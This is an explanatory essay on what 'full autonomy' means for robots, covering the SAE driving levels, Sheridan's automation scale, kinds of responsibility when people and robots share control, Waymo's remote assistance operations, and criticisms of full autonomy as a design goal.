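# Full robot autonomy as an ideal, and who is responsible when people and robots share control

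## What does it mean to call a robot autonomous?

Robot autonomy is a robot's ability to carry out a task without a person controlling it. Engineers usually treat it as a matter of degree, ranging from a person directing every movement from a distance to what they call full autonomy, where the robot does its whole task with no human involvement. Roboticists often describe full autonomy as their goal, but many of the robots now in homes, hospitals, warehouses and armies depend on people who watch them, help them or share the controls. When one of these robots injures somebody, it can be hard to establish who is responsible.

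Suppose a small delivery vehicle works on a closed university campus. On Monday, a driver in an office steers it over a wireless link, which engineers call teleoperation. On Tuesday, it steers itself along the same route while the same person watches a screen, ready to intervene, which is called supervised autonomy. On Wednesday, the person goes home and the vehicle makes its rounds alone. People might well call it an autonomous vehicle on all three days, meaning that it can drive itself, but it runs without an operator only on Wednesday.

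These arrangements can also follow one another within an hour. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a campus delivery vehicle that has a failure, parks itself at the roadside and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control.

Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, distinguishes supervised autonomy from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements from a console, and from full autonomy, in which the robot runs independently of human control. Supervised robots range from machines that hold a setting a person has chosen to machines that do expert work and consult a human expert when they need to. Li also argues that autonomy is always supervised in real applications, because people oversee work more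 closely the more dangerous it is. This claim is plausible for surgery but less plausible for low-risk work, such as a robot vacuuming an empty flat.

### Self-government and the absent operator

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and philosophers use it in a similar sense. An autonomous person governs herself, acting on her own reasons and motives rather than ones imposed by others. Theories of autonomy commonly include two families of conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's desires are really hers. In the best-known account of authenticity, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a person must endorse the desires she acts on. A smoker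 fails this test if she lights a cigarette because of a craving she wishes did not move her, though she may govern the rest of her life well.

A familiar difficulty for Frankfurt's account is that the wish to be rid of a craving may itself come from manipulation. It therefore seems to need endorsement by a higher wish, which would need endorsement by another. Some philosophers drop the endorsement requirement and identify autonomy with a set of abilities, such as thinking critically and responding to reasons. A machine could more easily come close to autonomy on this account than on Frankfurt's, but autonomy would still require far more than navigating a campus without collisions.

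Philosophers care about autonomy in large part because of accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, someone whose choices are really another person's seems to escape accountability for them, and people want to govern themselves partly because they want to be accountable.

Roboticists ordinarily use "autonomy" in a thinner sense than self-government. They mean operational autonomy, the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator's involvement while it is working. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A woman with paralysis who needs carers to feed and dress her depends on other people all day but still governs her own life. A robot vacuum can clean without help while everybody is out, but it doesn't govern itself, because it has no views about what is worth doing.

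SAE International dropped the word "autonomous" from its vocabulary because its meaning had become too confused. By its account, researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but the usage broadened until it meant little more than "automated". The association objects that a so-called autonomous vehicle may rely on outside communication for important functions, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate. It also objects that autonomy in law means self-governance, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and obeys its users' commands. Both objections are fair, but they have had little effect on how people, including robotics researchers, use the word.

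### What researchers mean by the word

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 research articles from four leading conferences and journals on human-robot interaction. The articles were published up to July 2023 and had "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 98 defined autonomy explicitly, while another 137 implied a definition. In 238, the word was just a label, as in "autonomous robot". The remaining 27 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work, or dealt only with human autonomy.

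Of the 235 papers with a definition, 178 (about three-quarters) used "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy. Shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot both contribute purposefully to what the robot does, came next with 49, though a paper could count under more than one form. Kim and colleagues made the reasonable guess that authors who used the label without defining it also had the operational sense in mind, if they had any. Four researchers worked through 40 papers together to agree on the categories, but after that most papers had only one reader. The sample also covers only one field, not all of robotics. These limitations don't undermine operational autonomy's wide lead over shared autonomy in the sample.

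When researchers use "autonomy" loosely, their findings can seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater robot autonomy led people to trust the robot more, and another in which it led them to trust it less. They attribute the difference to researchers varying different things under the same name, how often a human intervened in one study and how sophisticated the robot's thinking seemed in the other. If so, both findings could be true.

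Their remedy is to separate six forms of autonomy, including operational, intentional and shared autonomy. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself works towards a goal that it represents internally while it runs. It does not require self-awareness. A game-playing robot that evaluates the position and picks the move most likely to win has high intentional autonomy. Shared autonomy combines human and robot involvement, either in turns or at the same time, as when a person sets the direction and speed of an arm that is picking items off a shelf.

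A robot has more non-deterministic autonomy when people decide less about its actions before switching it on. A robot with instructions to go forward one metre and turn left has little of it, while a robot given only a destination has much more, because it must find its own path. This form of autonomy needs its own name because a robot can run without an operator and still have little of it. Nobody operates a factory arm that repeats the same weld all day, but its programmers fixed every movement in advance. Kim and colleagues admit that they do not know quite how to measure this form. One could count the conditional statements in the code, but the code would still determine what the robot does in any given situation.

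Cognitive autonomy covers the robot's reasoning, planning and, in a few studies, its moral judgement or ability to disregard a command. Physical autonomy covers its freedom to move about and keep itself powered. A robot's physical autonomy can change from one minute to the next. One robot in the review served as a passive walking aid that the user pushed, but in its "autonomous mode" it came to the user unaided.

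The most useful part of the scheme is a simple graph. Kim and colleagues let the human's and the robot's contributions vary independently, whereas earlier models mostly treated control as a fixed quantity, so that if the human did 90 per cent of the work, the robot had to be doing 10. The horizontal axis shows how uninvolved the human operator is, and the vertical axis shows how much goal-directed work the robot does. A teleoperated robot is low on both, since it would sit idle without its operator. A robot vacuum is far along the horizontal axis, and it also works towards a goal, unlike a robot that wanders at random with nobody in charge of it. A drone swarm would not fit on a single scale, because the drones and the person commanding them both do a great deal of purposeful work.

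In a swarm, close human involvement and extensive machine activity occur together, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. This matters for responsibility because we cannot work out the human's share of control by subtracting the robot's, as we could on the older picture.

The term "fully autonomous" means very little without a specified task and conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner runs alone within a room, but if its owner carries it from room to room, Kim and colleagues classify the arrangement as shared autonomy, with control passing back and forth. The same vacuum is therefore fully autonomous if the task is to clean one room, but not if the task is to clean the whole house.

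### Levels of automation

Engineers had been grading the division of work between people and machines for decades before that graph. In the 1970s nobody could build a robot to do one-of-a-kind jobs on the seabed by itself, so engineers had to decide how much computer help to add to a machine that a person steered. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels that engineers still use. At the lowest level, the person makes the whole decision and the computer carries it out. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it tells the person its choice early enough for them to stop it. From level seven the computer acts first and reports afterwards. It reports everything at level seven, only what the person asks for at level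 eight, and only what it selects at level nine. At level ten the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

SAE International grades driving automation differently, by who performs each part of the driving. The parts are steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is there, and the fallback, which means taking over or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when something fails. Choosing the destination and when to travel are not included. The grade also depends on whether the system is designed to work only in certain places and conditions, called its operating domain.

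| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
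| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

People easily misread the upper levels. Level 4 does not always require advanced engineering. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met its definition for decades because their operating domain is so simple. Level 5 requires a system to drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could, so even a Level 5 vehicle may pull over in a white-out and wait. Humans may still help vehicles at both levels. The standard allows remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a driverless vehicle without steering it, and distinguishes this from remote driving.

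A level describes whichever feature is switched on, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also reflects the role the designers expect a person to play, regardless of what that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on has neglected the driver's role but still holds it. Critics dispute whether a ladder of levels describes autonomy well, but regulators and manufacturers have built much of their language on it. The idea of an expected role also raises the question of who is responsible.

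### Four ways of being responsible

Suppose the campus vehicle knocks down a cyclist. "The operator was responsible" might mean that the operator helped cause the collision, had the job of watching the road, deserves blame, or must pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these claims, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. If a worn brake, a wet path and a distracted supervisor were together enough to injure the cyclist, but would not have been with any one of them missing, then each is a cause. The test does not rank causes, and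 it applies to physical conditions as well as people.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. A robot can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues reserve duties for people and institutions. They also propose criteria for a fair role. Whoever assigns the role should state it clearly and fit it to the context, and the person who holds it should be able to perform it without breaching other duties. Their example of an unrealistic role is requiring a person to take over an automated vehicle instantly. An organisation can easily write such a role into a job description, which is one reason to separate whether someone has a duty from whether they are to blame for failing to fulfil it.

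Duties are also owed to someone. The Edinburgh Declaration is a statement on responsibility for AI whose drafters wanted people to ask to whom an agent is responsible, as well as for what. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military teams of people and machines, takes up this point. The commander of a drone swarm answers to superiors and also owes something to the civilians below.

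Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or face a penalty. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both. This is the usual view of moral responsibility, but it is too strong for liability. As *What's my role?* (2024) acknowledges, the law can hold someone vicariously responsible who made no causal contribution. For example, an employer may owe damages for an employee's careless driving without necessarily being morally to blame.

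Porter and colleagues take the dominant view that AI systems are not moral agents, and so a robot cannot itself be to blame. Philosophers have defended this view in various ways, for example by arguing that such systems lack consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system does not act voluntarily, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. This is debatable, since many philosophers think that a person's choices can be voluntary even if earlier causes fixed them. But a robot's operational autonomy does not strengthen the case for blaming it, because working without an operator does not make a machine self-governing.

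A person can normally be fairly blamed for a harm only if she had enough control to affect whether it happened, and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and what might come of it. Porter and colleagues observe that people who build and use AI meet these two conditions less obviously than people who use ordinary tools. Engineers often give a learning system a goal without explicit instructions for reaching it, so they are less certain what it will do. So many people also shape the result that it is difficult to trace it fairly to any one of them.

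In the campus vehicle example, the conditions are less clearly met each day. On Monday the remote driver has the controls and the camera view, and if she hits the cyclist through inattention she is plainly to blame. On Tuesday she has a duty to watch and the means to stop the vehicle, but she controlled the outcome only if she had time to see the cyclist and act. On Wednesday nobody is operating the vehicle. The engineers and managers made their decisions weeks earlier, and whether they are to blame depends on what they could have foreseen then. If none of them meets the conditions, and it still seems that somebody ought to be responsible for the cyclist's injuries, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

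## How much do people still do behind robots called autonomous?

Driverless taxis on public roads have people to help them, unlike the campus vehicle on its Wednesday rounds. Deciding who should be held responsible for a collision requires knowing what those people do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service. Its cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company calls them fully autonomous. Staff respond remotely to the cars' requests for guidance, retrieve cars that get stuck, and clean and repair the fleet.

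### How a Waymo car gets help

The software in a Waymo car starts the exchange with a remote agent. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the car sends the agent a question about which lane they close. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, explained in a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey that the car may send a question even when it could confidently go on.

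A Waymo car's request for help goes to an available human agent who is trained and certified for that kind of question. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. In the simplest cases, the agent checks whether the cabin is empty or clean. In harder ones, the agent marks a lane as closed, suggests a particular lane, or proposes a path. On one blocked, narrow street, an agent guided a car into a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, so that a truck could get past.

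While it waits for an answer, the car keeps making its own driving decisions. According to McNamara, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The software checks any answer that arrives against what the sensors now detect, and may act on it, wait or reject it. In one case the car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car.

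If advice is not enough, a roadside crew drives the car away by hand. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. It can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Waymo's remote agents therefore advise the cars but do not drive or monitor them. Tuesday's supervisor on the campus, by contrast, is supposed to notice trouble. A Waymo agent learns of a problem only if the software detects it, so if the software makes an error with high confidence, the car may never request help.

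A power cut strained this arrangement on 20 December 2025, when traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, that 829 of its cars worked in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a human agent a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service just before 6 pm.

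During those eleven hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest people retrieved it by hand. Waymo objects that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that only an expert review of each one could show whether the car had needed help.

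Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) quotes a Waymo attorney, Allison Drutchas, who said that the usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive that night. Waymo concluded that it should be able to identify times and places where a car should proceed on its own judgement, without an answer. The number of requests depends on how cautious the company makes its cars as well as on how well they drive. If requests fall, the cars may have improved, or Waymo may have made them less cautious about proceeding without help.

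### How many people, and how often?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The median one-way signal delay between car and agent was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad.

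Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 vehicles per agent. The staffing figure is a weak clue to how often the cars need help, although Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treated it as an important one. The 3,000 vehicles include any that are charging or in a depot, and if only half were on the road, each agent would have about 21.

The larger problem is that the ratio doesn't show how often the cars request help. Suppose 1,500 cars are on the road and each request takes 15 seconds of an agent's time. If every car sends one request an hour, the requests occupy about six agents. If every car sends one every six minutes, they occupy about 63. Waymo could handle either workload with 70 people on duty, though the cars would request help ten times as often in the second case.

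Figures from later in 2026 are more informative. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California from July to September, or about four for every 100 rides and 4.9 for every 1,000 miles. The numbers come from data that companies must file under the regulator's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. They leave out requests resolved while the car was moving, so the total number of requests is probably much higher.

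McNamara wrote in February that requests per mile had fallen materially and that Waymo expected them to keep falling. In California, the rate of stops per mile was flat between the second and third quarters. This is a narrower measure over a single quarter, so it does not refute him, but it also does not support the idea that the need for help is quickly disappearing.

A rough calculation suggests that each agent handles fewer than two stops an hour. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February, or around 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty, and the estimate applies California's later rate of stops to that mileage. Agents presumably spend the rest of their time on briefer questions, on chores such as checking cabins, and on waiting in case of a surge. The estimate combines figures from different dates and places, and the fleet has since grown by half.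 Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it at 4,488 vehicles in November.

Remote agents are also a small part of Waymo's workforce. McNamara lists mechanics, electricians, security staff and others who keep the service going. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker describes removing human faeces from the cars. People whom Waymo does not employ also do some of the work. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) recounts how a robotaxi blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Emergency crews in San Francisco moved two more robotaxis during the power cut.

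Whether a robot is fully autonomous depends on the task, as with the robot vacuum that needs carrying between rooms. A Waymo car that drives across a city without asking anyone for help has done that task with full autonomy. Running a taxi service is a larger task, and it takes many people.

### When is advice a form of control?

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. The first finding in his office's March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, is that none of the seven disclosed how often people step in. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said only that the frequency "varies" for Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions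 in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. These percentages show that the mix of problems changed, but not whether the total number of interactions fell.

The companies were more forthcoming about what their staff can do and where they work, though less so about delays.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
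| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph prompt | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms; 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla is the exception, because its remote staff may take direct control as a last resort. They may do so only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or the emergency services. Even when brief, this is teleoperation, and it puts the employee in the position of Monday's campus driver. One of the crash reports Tesla has sent to the federal road safety regulator is classed as a remote operator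 collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

The other companies reply that their remote staff advise the vehicles but don't control them. Interiano compares Aurora's staff to the dispatchers who inform human truck drivers. Every company told Markey that its driving software would ignore dangerous advice, and several added that a vehicle that loses its connection will stop safely on its own. By this account, the software is still the driver, and the remote staff are helpful but not essential.

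This reply has considerable merit. A person who cannot brake or steer cannot prevent a collision that develops in half a second, and it would be unfair to treat her as if she could. The reply also considerably weakens Markey's complaint about delays. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. At 30 mph, a car covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. That distance matters much more to someone steering the car than to an agent who spends several seconds studying a picture of some cones, provided the car checks the agent's answer against the road as it is when the answer arrives.

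Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The agent could not steer the car but was still causally responsible, because that requires only that the agent's answer helped bring about what the car did.

"Advice" is also a poor description of some arrangements. May Mobility's staff approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This resembles level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the person consents, although May Mobility's software can still refuse a manoeuvre that the person has approved. A driver can ignore a dispatcher's suggestion and carry on, but a vehicle waiting for approval may stay where it is until somebody gives it. Waymo's cars were in a similar position at San Francisco's dark junctions.

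Markey's office argues that stopping when the connection fails shows how much the vehicles rely on people, while the companies see this as evidence that the vehicles don't rely on them. Both have a point, because a vehicle may avoid a crash without help but still need it to finish its journey. A taxi that pulls over safely and waits has met SAE International's requirement for a Level 4 fallback, even though its passenger hasn't reached their destination.

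The companies correctly say that their staff mostly do not drive the vehicles, but outsiders still need to know how often the staff help, as Markey argues. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he has asked the federal regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

### Shops, pavements and operating theatres

Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks from behind the refrigerated shelves in some Japanese convenience stores. Workers in Manila monitor them, and when a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it. The maker of the NEO home robot planned similar remote control for chores the robot had not learned.

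The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that each Manila worker looks after about 50 robots, which need a person to take over about 4 per cent of the time. That figure is more likely a share of the robots' attempts than of their running time, which would leave each worker with an average of two robots to operate at once. Waymo has a similar ratio of robots to workers, but its agents give advice when asked, whereas the Manila workers monitor the robots and take over.

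Small delivery robots have sometimes needed far closer attention. In 2019 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that Kiwi, a start-up whose robots carried food around Berkeley, employed people in Colombia to plot the robots' routes. A worker sent each robot a new point to head for every five to ten seconds and could handle up to three robots, which meant giving an instruction every two or three seconds. Here the workload does show how much the robots depended on people, because the *Chronicle* gave the rate of instructions as well as the number of robots. The robots controlled their own wheels, but the workers were acting almost continuously, so calling their part "advice" would be misleading.

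Surgeons usually control surgical robots themselves. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots*, reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. They graded each on a scale from Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who remains in control, to Level 5, full autonomy. They placed 86 per cent at Level 1. Only 6 per cent reached Level 3, where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once the surgeon has approved it, and none went higher. The review covers only cleared robots, so it doesn't show what laboratory robots can do.

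A 2025 experiment at Johns Hopkins University went much further. Researchers trained a system called SRT-H on recordings of people performing part of a gallbladder removal with a surgical robot. One part of the software uses camera images to choose the next step and outputs it as an instruction in ordinary language. A second part turns the instruction into arm movements. If a grasp goes wrong, the first part can issue a correction, such as moving the left arm a little to the right.

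In tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. It completed the 17-step sequence all eight times, while people only monitored and made no corrections. This was full autonomy for one stage of an operation, on tissue that neither bled nor moved with a patient's breathing. In a whole operation using the system as tested, a surgeon would still have to expose the duct and artery beforehand and cut the gallbladder away from the liver afterwards.

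## Is full autonomy the wrong goal for robots?

Roboticists who mention full autonomy mostly treat it as desirable but still some way off. Kim and colleagues quote one study that calls it "an essential objective", and others that call it "not yet practical" or "far from reality". Critics reply that full autonomy is an incoherent idea, that no robot has achieved it, or that nobody should want it. They often make these complaints together, but the complaints fit together badly, because robots can't fall short of an ideal that makes no sense.

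The complaints about full autonomy also need different evidence. Full autonomy is a coherent idea if people specify the task and conditions, and some robots have achieved it for narrow tasks. Only the complaint that it is undesirable is partly right. Full autonomy is a poor goal for robots in general, but a good one for some jobs.

### Is the idea coherent?

In the best-known criticism, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, or self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. NASA feared an expensive failure, so it had a large team of engineers manage them closely and never fully used the rovers' ability to act alone.

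Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people let a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle. The managers of the campus delivery vehicle would be over-trusting it if they sent it out alone in snow that was beyond its abilities. Even a capable machine that is free to act can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

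Bradshaw and colleagues go beyond calling for clearer language and call the term "autonomous system" a misnomer. They argue that no machine or person is competent at every task in every situation. They see autonomy as a relation between a machine, its work and its situation, so engineers cannot install it like a component. A thermostat controls a house's heating without help, but it would not be competent outdoors in Antarctica. A US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but relies on a team, which relies on the rest of the Navy.

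The four researchers cite in support the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report to the US Department of Defense from its outside advisers. The report says commanders should accept that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It argues that people supervise every system to some degree and that designers set the limits on what a machine may decide. David Woods, one of the four, also served on the board's task force, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

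These arguments succeed against the idea of a robot that could do anything, anywhere, without help, but not against the more modest idea of a robot that does a stated task in stated conditions with no human involvement. The thermostat fits this description. Its designers set its limits, but they are not involved while it runs, just as a driving instructor is not involved in a former pupil's journey to work. The comparison with soldiers is also weaker than it seems, because a soldier who depends on the army for food, orders and ammunition can still complete a patrol without radioing for advice.

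Kim and colleagues find the word "full" clear for only one of their six forms of autonomy. Full operational autonomy means that the operator's involvement is close to zero. They consider the word unclear for the other five, and it is easy to see why:

- **Shared autonomy** is highest when the person and the robot are about equally involved, so having more of it would not remove the person.
- **Intentional autonomy** might be full when a robot never loses sight of its goal, or only when it chooses its own goals.
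- **Non-deterministic autonomy**, taken to the limit, would mean that nobody had settled anything about the robot's behaviour beforehand, including its job.
- **Cognitive autonomy** might be full when a robot reasons well about everything it meets, or when it is free to disobey.
- **Physical autonomy** might mean being able to go anywhere, or never needing to recharge.

Kim and colleagues suggest that robot autonomy could be measured against ideals of human autonomy. A more advanced robot might, for example, reflect on its own choices and criticise them. That may be a sensible aim for some future machine, but it has no obvious use in a warehouse. An engineer who sets out to build a "fully autonomous" warehouse robot almost certainly means operational autonomy.

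### Can a robot be independent of the people it learns from?

Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, object to measuring autonomy by the absence of people. They call a machine autonomous only if it can learn and adapt. A machine that follows instructions fixed in advance is merely automatic, however little help it needs. Their example is a driverless underground train, although a similar airport shuttle counts as Level 4 on SAE International's scale.

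Pianca and Santucci argue that a robot working among people, in a home or a hospital, has to behave acceptably there, but its programmers cannot write down everything this requires. Ethical rules conflict, many are unspoken, and they differ between cultures. If programmers could supply a complete rulebook, the robot would be just another automatic machine. The robot therefore has to learn from the people around it, and they need it to be adaptable, so its autonomy grows out of mutual dependence. Pianca and Santucci would build in a few basic prohibitions, such as one against harming sentient beings, and have the robot learn the rest through experience.

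This is a good account of how a social robot might become competent, but it says less about what the robot needs afterwards. A nurse learns her judgement from colleagues and can then work a night shift alone. Pianca and Santucci accept that supervision can shrink as a robot learns, but insist that it never disappears. One of their reasons is that designers' limits always remain, which repeats the board's argument. Changing social norms, a reason they don't give, would not require constant supervision. A robot that stopped learning from people would gradually become out of date, but its owners could retrain it every few months and let it work unsupervised in between. Pianca and Santucci also set aside robots exploring the seabed or other planets, where there is hardly anyone whose social norms a robot could break.

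They use "full autonomy" differently, to mean a machine's capacity to decide its own ultimate goals. They think today's robots lack this capacity, because their final goals come from people, even when those goals are as general as "be curious". By this definition, a self-driving taxi that never needed help would not be fully autonomous, because it would still go where its passengers asked.

*Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), by the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio, is mainly about confusion between these meanings. When computer scientists call a program autonomous, they mean that it can work out what to do without step-by-step instructions from a person. Other people associate the word with human freedom, and may imagine a machine with its own interests that nobody can control. Johnson and Verdicchio also warn of "sociotechnical blindness", in which people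 overlook the designers, owners, operators and institutions that make the machine work.

A word can mislead people even when experts use it precisely. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports a similar worry from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reimer thinks the public distrusts driverless cars partly because of how companies have presented them. An empty driver's seat suggests that people are no longer involved, though remote staff may be helping. Companies could fix this by describing the help, without giving up the idea that a car can complete a trip alone.

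### The trouble with climbing a ladder

A Defense Science Board task force recommended that the Department of Defense give up levels of autonomy altogether. It had seen the military services, and even separate groups within one service, spend a great deal of time and money defining autonomy and dividing it into levels.

Thomas Sheridan's scale, which led to many later ones, gave people a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment of a mission, according to the Defense Science Board. The problem was more that planners had turned its levels into a roadmap, with each level a harder milestone on the way to the top. But a mission consists of many functions, several running at once, and people and machines can share each one differently. A drone may hold its course by itself while one person points its camera and another decides whether to fire, so no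 single level describes it.

The board thought the roadmaps had also led to bad machines. Engineers concentrated on adding functions to the vehicle and neglected the displays and tools that would let an operator see whether it was doing what the mission required. The services had to use extra staff to make up for what was missing. The machines were also brittle, meaning they worked well in expected conditions and badly in others.

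Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that it is often unclear whether an action belongs higher or lower on the scale, since a machine can be weak in self-sufficiency and strong in self-directedness at once. In their view, the levels treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as if designers could hand them over in the same way. The levels also encourage designers to think about dividing up the work, when many of the hard problems concern how people and machines can improve each other's performance. Pianca and Santucci object that using such a scale to guide design implies that the highest level is always best.

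The board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. They should ask what the machine does for each person involved, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes from take-off to landing. They should also look for hidden trade-offs, since a change that makes results more precise in familiar conditions may leave the system less able to cope with surprises.

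These criticisms count more against using levels to plan development than against using them to assign tasks to people and machines. Drivers need to know whether they have to watch the road, and they can learn that from SAE International's scale. The definitions don't rank a Level 4 car as a better product than a Level 2 car, although the numbering makes it easy to think they do.

Although the board said that there are no fully autonomous systems, it wanted the military to use more autonomy. It complained that the services were neglecting proven abilities, such as automatic take-off and landing, or returning to base when communications fail. It blamed this partly on alarming images of computers taking uncontrolled action, and thought that talk of levels of autonomy made those fears worse.

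### Has any robot reached it?

The historian and engineer David Mindell, who has worked with undersea robots, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that robots have not been heading towards full autonomy. In the extreme environments where robots have the longest record, he finds people and machines becoming more closely connected. He rejects the idea that people first do a job in person, then do it by remote control, and finally leave it to machines.

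Oceanographers explored the deep sea in crewed submersibles, then with robots on cables, and later with robots that could swim without a cable. But engineers added acoustic links to the robots without cables so that scientists on the ship could follow and redirect their work. In the air, the Predator drone had nobody on board but needed a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, with many more people to maintain it and study its video. In space, the Apollo guidance computer could land the spacecraft automatically, yet on all six Moon landings the commander took partial control for the final descent. The Mars rovers carried out plans that scientists and engineers on Earth had spent hours preparing.

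Two years earlier, Bradshaw and colleagues had likewise observed that experts played crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging uses of robots at the time, including military drones, undersea vehicles and machines for inspecting disaster sites. They thought experts were involved partly because the machines were still limited and partly because joint work with people was part of the mission.

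This history is good evidence that earlier robots did not reach full autonomy in large and difficult tasks, but weaker evidence about future robots. Mindell chose expensive machines built in small numbers, many of them for exploration. Scientists want to be involved in exploration because they don't know beforehand what will be interesting, but hardly anyone wants to be that closely involved in moving boxes or washing dishes.

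Taxis are a better test, since most trips are routine. Mindell was sceptical about Google's plan to take the driver out of the car. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since done it, so his scepticism went too far. But the company still relies on remote agents and roadside crews, as he might have expected.

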